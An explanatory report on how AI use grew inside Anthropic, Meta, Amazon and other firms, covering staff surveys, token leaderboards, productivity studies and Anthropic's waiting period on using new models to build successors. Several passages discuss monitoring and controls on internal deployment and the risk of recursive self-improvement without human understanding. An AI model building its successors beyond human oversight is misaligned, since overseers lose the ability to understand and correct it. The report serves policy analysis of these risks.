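In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. About one in seven put the gain above 100%.

Part of that gain was extra work. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as building small tools or writing documentation. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so these tasks come to about 16% of everything they did.

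Although respondents used Claude often, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They mostly handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept strategy and design for themselves. But the transcripts show that they gradually gave Claude Code more autonomy. Between February and August, the longest run of actions it took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per transcript, and the number of human messages fell by a third.

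The survey has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledged. About half of the respondents had answered a general post in the company's chat system, and such posts tend to attract people with strong views. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the respondent's name, and people may praise their employer's product more when they have to identify themselves. It also asked about the previous year's use in bands of 20 percentage points, so the average of 28% is less precise than it looks because someone at 25% ticked the same box as someone at 35%.

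The productivity figure is the least certain because it relies on people judging their own speed. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, had found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them on code they knew well. Anthropic replied that its staff tended not to give Claude the kinds of tasks that had slowed METR's developers down. It also reported that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. That count does not depend on memory, but it does not show whether each change was as large or useful as before.

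Anthropic has kept surveying staff about their use of its models. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit METR's assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommended a larger sample, better framing and finer answer options for these surveys.

### Worries about skills and mentoring

Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed were afraid of losing skills. An engineer who looks for a bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the bug, so the engineer learns less. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by relying on Claude. One person worried much more about being able to supervise Claude than about keeping their skills for their own sake. Some engineers occasionally did tasks by hand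 that they knew Claude could do, to stay sharp.

Others were relaxed. One admitted losing skills but expected to get them back if they ever mattered again, and another doubted that programming would go back to how it was.

Employees had also begun to ask Claude first when they had questions they once took to colleagues. One employee sent it 80% to 90% of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees had noticed no change in how their team worked together. Those most at risk may be people who learned to program with Claude from the start. One senior engineer said they could judge Claude's answers only because they had learned the hard way, and that a beginner would need deliberate effort to develop the same ability.

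### The newest figures

*80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code merged at Anthropic. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The 26% figure is hard to compare with the 2025 survey, because a person may let Claude lead a project while still checking every result, and few respondents would have called that full delegation.

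*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) described a company that had reorganised its work around agents. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. For a 40-hour week, that is 240 agent hours, or six agents running throughout the working day.

Output per person rose too. Anthropic produced more code per employee, closed more sales per sales representative and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than the 2025 survey because it doesn't rely on self-assessment, and comparing people with themselves means the result can't be explained by the best workers adopting AI first. Other causes remain possible, such as people taking up a new tool just when their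 workload grows.

As staff used more agents, they also had more output to read. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, staff built tools to make the agents' work visible and monitored it. In 2025 most respondents had described checking Claude's output closely, but a year later many could no longer have checked all of it and still had time for much else.

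Anthropic was also hiring a smaller share of junior people for technical jobs. This happened while agent use was growing, but that does not prove that agents caused it. If it continues, the worry about mentoring will change, since there will be fewer junior engineers to ask questions.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and it published the October study only weeks before its shares began trading.

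### How heavy use arises without an order

The simplest explanation for the heavy use is that the tools were good and staff had them early. Anthropic acknowledged that early access to new tools puts its engineers in a privileged position. Many engineers at Google and Meta also wanted Claude Code, so loyalty to the company cannot fully explain the enthusiasm of Anthropic's engineers.

Colleagues' habits also encourage use. One employee disliked that the usual reply to a question was "have you asked Claude?" Nobody has to enforce this habit, because once most people ask Claude first, going straight to a colleague can seem like wasting that colleague's time. By 2026, agents were also taking part in the company's chat channels, so even an employee who never started one would come across their work.

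Workloads may matter most, although the evidence is indirect. No published document shows Anthropic setting anyone's workload on the assumption that they will use AI. But if colleagues are 50% more productive with Claude, an equally able engineer who works without it finishes only two-thirds as much. A manager who plans the next quarter from what the team finished in the last one will build AI help into the schedule without mentioning it. Hiring fewer junior people has a similar effect, because it leaves fewer people to do the routine tasks.

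In 2025, staff could decline to use Claude for a particular task. Some kept the work they enjoyed for themselves, and one didn't use Claude for jobs that would take less than 10 minutes. Refusing to use it at all would have been much harder, and by 2026 it was probably impractical in most technical jobs. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation skills, so an engineer whose main strength is writing good code by hand is less likely to be hired.

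There is no public evidence that Anthropic has penalised anyone for avoiding AI, or that anyone there has tried to avoid it completely. An employee who did would stand out for working slowly, whereas a company that counts tokens would notice that they weren't using AI. Judging people by their speed is fairer to someone who can do the work well without AI, but it doesn't protect someone who is slower for a good reason, such as checking an agent's work carefully.

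### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Some of this work runs on models that the public cannot use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The announcement came in April 2026, so the model was in internal use by March at the latest. Most outsiders had to wait longer, because Anthropic at first only previewed it.

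Maheshwari and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as a new class of model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks. Developers use such internal periods for safety tests and further improvement, and often for ordinary work. There is no public information on how many people used Mythos Preview during those weeks or what they used it for.

An unreleased model can spread among staff the same way a released one does. An engineer with a difficult bug has good reason to pick the strongest model available, and may not care whether customers can buy it yet.

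In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed "full internal deployment" of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, which does not name the model.

### What the 14-day wait covers

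That disclosure appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposes principles for US legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Press coverage sometimes conflated these steps. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but Johnson, for example, described it as a delay to the model's release.

| Measure | What it holds back | For how long |
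|---|---|---|
| Later start to pretraining | The next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Pause on general release | Public access to new frontier models | Until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve |
| Limited internal deployment | Staff use of one frontier model | While testing continued |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

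*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the waiting period applies to every model that "advances the frontier". For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might grow longer.

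The waiting period restricts only one purpose, so it doesn't affect most staff use. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model on a Monday. On Tuesday, a lawyer could use it to review a contract, and a safety researcher could start looking for its faults. A researcher who wanted help designing the next model's training would have to wait two weeks or use an older model. The wait will also test, on a small scale, how well Anthropic's researchers can manage without their newest model.

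Some uses are harder to classify. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei describing writing code to filter data as one of the "mundane and unremarkable" ways AI companies have long used their models. But if the data is for training the next model, better filtering makes that model more capable, and the waiting period would seem to rule out this use. It is also unclear when the waiting period starts. Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its training had ended, and a period that begins "after training" may not cover such early versions.

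Amodei's reason for the wait is recursive self-improvement. He describes a spectrum that runs from mundane uses of AI to "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. The wait is meant as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full RSI. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

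The rule is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily see what Anthropic's researchers do with a new model. The company has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models, and these evaluators may be able to tell whether researchers follow the rule.

### The proposed legal wait and its critics

Amodei wants Congress to impose a much longer wait on the whole industry. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. During that time, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

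The length of the wait matters a lot when new models arrive quickly. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for 46 of those days. With a 60-day wait, they can never use the newest model, because the company has finished the next one by the time they get access. With a 90-day wait, they are always one or two models behind.

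Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, pointed out that Anthropic's own trial was far shorter than the wait Amodei was asking for. Competition may explain the difference. Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, whereas a law would delay its American rivals too.

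Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomed waiting periods but wanted longer ones. In the group's model, if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait while AI rapidly sped up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay to pretraining would add only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

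These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the legal wait, the group assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland called generous. Amodei's proposal covers only significant improvements, so a company might avoid it by making many small ones instead.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If they need many years, waiting a few months achieves little, and the United States would probably need an agreement with China to slow down for long enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as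 possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

Other critics oppose the research itself. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A waiting period would slow that research but still allow it.

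## What happened when companies counted AI use

By April 2026 a Meta employee had built a leaderboard, named Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models, that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. It became the best-known example of tokenmaxxing. The employee built it independently, not under a company mandate, and no report links anyone's rank on it to their pay or performance rating.

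### Claudeonomics

The Information revealed Meta's leaderboard of employee AI use on April 6. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* (2026) reports that the leaderboard drew on company data about more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 heaviest users. Those users could earn badges from bronze to emerald and titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days, the leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens.

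Two current employees said some colleagues left agents running for hours on research tasks to raise their scores. Engineers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer that people near the top were producing throwaway work, which was obvious to anyone who looked up their prompts. One engineer also linked some outages to careless use of AI-generated code. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, so they show that padding happened but not how much of the 60 trillion it explains.

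The leaderboard disappeared two days after the story broke. A notice in its place said that it had been meant as fun and had closed "due to data from this dashboard being shared externally". Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down at their own discretion and that the company had not asked them to (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). The Pragmatic Engineer, however, wrote that Meta had abolished the leaderboard after a backlash on social media, and Gizmodo's *Cast Adrift, Meta Employees Have No Idea Who the ‘Token Legend’ Is* credited Meta with building it. Meta's statement is on the record, but an employee whose side project had just embarrassed the company would probably have felt pressure to remove it without being asked.

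Company policy still contributed to Claudeonomics' influence on employees. Meta ran a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers, and some employees thought high token use meant a good rating under the new review criterion.

One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra use so that it could train its next coding model on records of agents at work. This probably doesn't explain the leaderboard, since one employee built it and Meta was soon trying to keep the output of rivals' models out of its training data.

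Munis reported that OpenAI, like Meta, had a leaderboard where employees could compare their token use, and that its top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. That was about three times the weekly rate of Meta's top user.

### What 60 trillion tokens cost

Dividing 60 trillion tokens by 85,000 employees gives an average of about 706 million each over the 30 days, or 24 million a day. The top user's 281 billion tokens were less than half a percent of the total, but about 400 times the 30-day average.

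Agents can process far more text than a person could read or write because they reread the same material at every step. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) followed one developer who used Claude Code for 28 days, sometimes leaving it to run unattended. Requests averaged about 480,000 tokens each and totaled 15.3 billion, more than 20 times the average at Meta.

Press reports put the cost of Meta's 60 trillion tokens at about $900 million, or $15 per million. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens (text the model reads) and $25 per million output tokens. Wallstreetcn explained that the $15 was the average of these two prices. This average gives input and output equal weight, as if Meta's agents wrote as much as they read.

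Coding agents read far more than they write, and most of what they read is text they have already sent to the model. A developer such as Anthropic can cache its processing of that text and reuse it, which costs less than processing the text again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that suppliers therefore bill cached text at a steep discount. Anthropic's price list from May, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), gives prices of $0.50 per million tokens for reading from the cache and $6.25 per million for storing text in it for five minutes.

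In *State of AI coding spend*, which pooled usage data that 800 developers had chosen to submit, 94.8% of tokens were cache reads, 4.2% were cache writes, 0.8% were new input and only 0.2% were output. At Opus 4.6 prices, a million tokens in this mix would cost

0.948 × $0.50 + 0.042 × $6.25 + 0.008 × $5 + 0.002 × $25 ≈ $0.83.

The table shows what 60 trillion tokens would cost under different assumptions. The developer in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* used later Opus models with the same list prices.

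| Assumed mix of tokens | Price per million | Cost of 60 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Half input, half output | $15.00 | $900 million |
| All new input | $5.00 | $300 million |
| Mix submitted by 800 developers | $0.83 | $50 million |
| One developer's use over 28 days | $0.57 | $34 million |
| All read from the cache | $0.50 | $30 million |

With a realistic mix, the estimate falls by about 95%. Munis used the $5 price for new input to calculate that the top user alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The two realistic mixes lower that figure to between $160,000 and $230,000. The Pragmatic Engineer guessed that Meta's total could still exceed $100 million after a bulk discount, but caching alone would bring the bill below $100 million.

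This correction holds only if Claudeonomics counted cached text. If it didn't, the 60 trillion tokens would be only about 5% of the true total, and the $900 million figure would be roughly right by accident. But the average employee would then have used nearly 14 billion tokens in a month, almost as many as the developer whose agent ran day and night, which is hard to believe of a workforce that includes lawyers and salespeople.

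The estimates are also uncertain because Meta's staff used models from OpenAI and Google and tools built in-house as well, and the prices Meta pays are not public. In June Meta told staff it was on track to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026, but $50 million a month comes to only $600 million a year. Either use kept growing quickly, as Meta said it had, or Meta's mix of tokens was more expensive than that figure assumes. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI industry, later estimated that Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices. For 85,000 people that is about $350 million a month, well above the cached estimates but still far below $900 million.

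### Amazon's assurance

Amazon's management wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times reported that some staff were using an internal tool, MeshClaw, to raise their totals by automating unnecessary tasks. MeshClaw lets employees create agents that can sort email, post in Slack, a chat program, and start code deployments, according to The Decoder. Agents run only to raise a total can waste money, and they may also act on real systems.

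Amazon had told employees that the statistics would not count in performance reviews, but several did not believe it. "Managers are looking at it," one said, and another described "so much pressure to use these tools". Amazon later restricted access to team-wide figures so that only the employee and their manager could see them, according to NeuronFeed. This reduced the competition between colleagues, but managers, whose opinions matter most in a review, could still see the figures. Employees cannot check whether a manager has ignored a low figure.

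The weekly target and the leaderboard also encouraged different behaviour. A developer can meet a weekly target with one request, but on a leaderboard colleagues can always overtake them, however high their total. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, eventually told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," and Amazon scrapped the internal tracking, according to Fortune (2026).

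### Why a rewarded input stops tracking output

Employees use up tokens to produce work. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* compares counting them to judging truck drivers by how much fuel they burn. As long as nobody rewards fuel use, drivers who burn a lot have usually driven a long way. Similarly, before anyone ranked employees by tokens, a high total usually meant that someone had found a lot for agents to do.

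A reward gives people a second reason to use tokens, and padding is easy because the employer pays and the employee only has to leave an agent running. The developer in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* used about 550 million tokens a day. At that rate, a Meta employee could match an average colleague's monthly use in less than a day and a half. Once a few people do this, the top places in the ranking go to those who are best at padding. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

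Even when employees don't pad their usage, a token count can rank bad work above good. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places. When OpenAI's Codex failed to repair a bug, it used 32.5% more input tokens and 156% more output tokens than when it succeeded. An engineer who explains a task clearly and gets a correct answer at once will therefore score lower than one whose agent struggles.

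People who don't care about winning also start padding their AI use. The Microsoft engineer who admitted to tokenmaxxing asked AI questions whose answers were already in the documentation, which took ten times as long as looking them up. An engineer at the software company Salesforce told The Pragmatic Engineer that staff could see a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two coding tools and look up what any colleague had spent. Many aimed for slightly above the average. If everybody does that, the average keeps rising without anyone getting more done.

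The online retail software company Shopify avoided much of this by treating a high count as a reason to ask questions. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talks to the heaviest users about what they are building, which would make padding embarrassing. Shopify also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, and the employee can restore it if the use was deliberate. These cutoffs have caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems. The company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

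### The case for heavy use

Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in February 2026 that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was "5x to 10x more productive". He called this "easy money" and said to keep doing it with "no limit".

The conclusion follows if the figures are right. An engineer who costs twice as much and produces five times as much cuts the cost of each piece of work to 40% of what it was, and at ten times the output it falls to 20%. The spending breaks even when output doubles. But Bosworth chose an outstanding engineer as the example and did not explain how the gain was measured. If a colleague spends the same amount and becomes 20% more productive, each piece of work costs two-thirds more than before.

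Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. By the same arithmetic, that engineer would have to become 50% more productive to justify the cost. At the $0.57 rate, $250,000 a year buys about 36 billion tokens a month, roughly 50 times the average on Claudeonomics. Huang did not explain why the figure should be half of salary, and Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens.

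A better argument for rewarding use is that people are slow to change how they work. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that tokenmaxxing did not "sound very healthy", but that most people won't try something new without an incentive. The technology analyst Noah Brier defended Meta on similar grounds, saying that a huge organisation sometimes has to overcorrect on purpose. This argument can justify rewarding use while staff learn the tools, but it is a weak reason to keep a ranking once most of them use AI every day, because the ranking then mainly encourages existing users to use it more.

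### A company that ordered a doubling

The best evidence on how a mandate affects output comes from outside the frontier developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company put no limit on token spending. The study used company records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

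The company reached its target in the tenth month.

| Measure | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
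| Claude Code spending per developer per month | $42 | $856 |

To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it. They removed trends that affected everyone by using developers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group. They measured output in logarithms so that separate effects could be added. In their simpler model, log output rose by 0.14 when a developer started using AI and by a further 0.45 as use accumulated, while the months after the order contributed −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. These effects total 0.54, which is a gain of about 72% (e^0.54 ≈ 1.72). Their preferred model, which accounts for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, gives a gain of 46%.

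The order therefore seems to have had little direct effect, though many developers began using Claude Code in the wave that followed. It may have worked by getting people to start. The gains built up gradually, reaching a doubling after about nine months of use. This supports the case for an early push, but also suggests that a company checking for results after one quarter will be disappointed.

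Developers can easily game a target for pull requests by splitting work into small pieces, so He and colleagues checked for this. Pull requests had become larger, and the share with ten lines or fewer had fallen. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, but the extra days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Most of the increase was therefore probably real activity, although the number of features does not measure whether customers wanted them.

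Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment, and the company moved much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total was also growing, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

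He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't capture faults that take months to appear, or code that works but is hard to maintain.

Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so the AI cost per pull request grew more than tenfold. Spending in April was still $856 per developer, less than a tenth of the $10,600 per employee that the $900 million estimate implies for Meta, which is another reason to doubt that estimate.

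Developers in the study chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods found smaller average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The gain was also concentrated in newer code. In projects that began before 2022, it was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for other companies.

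### More code, but few more releases

A pull request is closer to useful output than a token, but it is still an early stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and records of their AI use. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, before and after the adoption. The effect on commits (saved changes to code) grew with each generation of tools. Autocomplete, which finishes lines as a programmer types, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

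The increase was much smaller at later stages of development. The 180% rise in commits came with a 50% rise in the number of projects and a 30% rise in releases, the versions that developers make available to users. The gap was wider for interactive agents alone, with lines of code rising by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, according to IT Brew. On those figures, the average pull request became about five times as long, which helps to explain why reviewers struggle.

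Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, much like the review delays that one Google employee described. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. A standard formula with this elasticity shows what it means:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but with any weights of this kind the human part of the work soon limits output.

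Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately, but total app use had not. A company that rewards commits or tokens is therefore rewarding the part of the work that AI has already sped up. To get more finished software, it would do better to add reviewers or make testing faster.

Neither study shows what mandates did at Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. The company that He and colleagues studied bought its AI tools and did not train frontier models. Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records, according to Quartz (2026), but they measured the effect of the tools, not of any employer's order to use them. Releases are also a poor measure of output for a service like Google Search, which engineers change all the time. Neither study measures what frontier developers learn from their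 own staff's use of the tools.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides the closest evidence from inside one of these companies. It followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. After adjusting for time spent coding, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it. But engineers choose when to use Copilot, and may use it most in weeks when the work suits it. All three researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The result suggests that Copilot helps people write code, but it cannot show whether pressure to use Copilot helps.

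### From leaderboards to budgets

By the middle of 2026, employers had begun to treat tokens as a cost. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and capped employees' spending in June, Fortune reported. In late July, *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) described employers changing their incentives as the bills arrived.

Meta had started to change course in April, when Bosworth wrote to staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". This is consistent with his praise for the engineer who spent a salary's worth of tokens, because he based that praise on the engineer's output. But employees could easily misread "no limit" when their colleagues were collecting badges.

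On June 9 Meta told about 6,000 employees in a memo that it planned to limit token use. Meta described an "exponential increase" in AI use and said that employees and teams could neither see nor control their own consumption, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. A new dashboard, AI Gateway, would show usage and spending in one place, and automatic alerts would flag sudden increases. Budgets and allocations would follow in 2027. The Information (2026) noted that the memo came only weeks after Meta pushed employees to adopt AI tools.

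SemiAnalysis doubted that cuts were widespread. It estimated that the heaviest customers, who account for most of AI suppliers' revenue, were very unlikely to spend less in 2026. A company that sets budgets can still spend more in total than before while deciding more carefully who gets the tokens and for what.

Budgets do not end a mandate either, because a company can set a minimum and a maximum at once. Salesforce set both for a time, although staff could exceed the maximum by pressing a button. Microsoft introduced budgets for its divisions in July and still expected its engineers to use AI. Amazon stopped its tracking, but no report says it stopped expecting developers to use AI every week. These companies changed their measures of AI use more than their mandates. Meta did weaken its mandate, at least on paper, when it removed AI use from its review guidance in September as well as ruling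 out token counts.

Judging people by results removes the reason to leave an agent running overnight, but it can still pressure them to use AI. The company that He and colleagues studied counted pull requests rather than tokens, but few of its engineers could have doubled their output by hand. An engineer at Meta who avoids AI may now face the same problem. Token budgets could also make comparisons between colleagues less fair, since an engineer with a small allocation may have to compete with one who has ten times as much.

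## Whether mandates make firms dependent on unreleased models

A company that has told everyone to use AI may find it hard to stop. Dependence means how much work a firm would lose, and for how long, if it withdrew a given model. The answer varies with what staff would use instead, so there are two quantities to measure:

- The total loss is the share of output a firm would lose if it withdrew all AI.
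- The fallback loss is the share it would lose if staff went back from the newest internal model to the best released one.

Only the fallback loss measures dependence on an unreleased model. A mandate could greatly increase the total loss while barely changing the fallback loss.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a firm's output is 100 with its newest internal model, 85 with the best released model and 40 with no AI.

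| What staff use | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Newest internal model | 100 | None |
| Best released model | 85 | 15% (fallback loss) |
| No AI | 40 | 60% (total loss) |

This firm depends heavily on AI, but mostly on AI that anyone can buy. It could stop using its internal model and still produce 85% of its current output.

Part of the total loss is output that the firm gained from AI. If the same firm produced 60 before it had any AI, then AI added 40 of the 60 points it stands to lose. The other 20 are lost ability, perhaps because staff have forgotten how to work without AI or the firm now employs fewer of them. Lost ability is more worrying, since the firm can't get it back just by returning to its old methods.

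Losses can also be larger at first. If output fell to 70 for four weeks while engineers adapted their tools to the released model, then rose to 85, the firm would lose nearly 20% of its output over a 13-week quarter.

No frontier developer appears to have published either figure, but estimates of productivity gains give a rough idea of the total loss. He and colleagues studied a company that ordered its engineers to double their output, and their preferred estimate was a gain of 46%. A firm that lost that gain would lose 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or about 32%, of its output. Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger gain from Claude Mythos Preview, fourfold on average, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). If staff were comparing it with working without AI, losing all AI would reduce their output by 75%. But people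 are poor judges of their own speed, and neither calculation includes any loss in staff's ability to work without AI.

The fourfold gain alone is not enough to calculate how much productivity Anthropic's staff would have lost by going back to the best released model. The loss would have been 10% if that model had made them 3.6 times as productive, and 50% if it had made them only twice as productive.

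Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how much of their internal computing for running models goes to internally deployed ones, and how those models' abilities differ from those of public models. Both facts would help, but Charnock and colleagues count any model that does sensitive work such as AI research as "internally deployed", even if it is also on sale, so developers would have to report unreleased models separately. Heavy use of unreleased models would still not prove that a firm depends on them, because staff may use the newest model for everything and lose little by going back to the previous one.

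### Workflows built around one model

A mandate could make a firm dependent on unreleased models by leading teams to rebuild their work around agents, as OpenAI's teams did with instruction files and skills. Much of this material is plain text that an older model or a rival's model can also read. But engineers adjust instructions and tests to suit a particular model, and a different model may respond badly to them.

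*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production AI system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month, while 13% found it almost effortless. In 45% of cases, the company had to rework the application after performance dropped, or went back to the original model.

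These results probably overstate how hard it is to switch models in staff tools. A production system has to behave predictably without much supervision, whereas an engineer using a coding agent can notice a bad answer and rephrase the request. Sudhanshu Bist, a vice president at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said at a VentureBeat event that he would let a small model finish an open-source coding challenge that a larger one had started, but would probably keep the existing model in a production system. Going back to a recent model should also be easier than moving to an unfamiliar one, because the old instructions and tests still exist. Some of the surveyed companies went back to their previous model when a swap went badly.

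The problem is harder when a company has trained a model further on its own data. PayPal decided to do less of this partly because "you have to now fine-tune again with the new model", its head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told Marshall. Google's models trained on its private code could cause the same problem on a far larger scale. An engineer who switched from one of them to a general model would be without the information about Google's systems that this training provides until somebody supplied it another way.

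There is little sign that mandates are the main cause of dependence on unreleased models. Teams rebuild their workflows around agents when agents work well enough to justify the effort. OpenAI's March deadline may have brought some of that work forward, but most of its engineers' AI use had already shifted to Codex. None of the companies in the survey is known to have swapped models or built its application because of a mandate.

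### What happens to skills

People who let AI do their work may fail to learn new skills or may lose skills they already have. Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence for the failure to learn than for the loss of existing skills.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had programmed in Python at least once a week for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request, and the other coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

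The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions. Anthropic suggests that the hand coders learned to debug by making and fixing more mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

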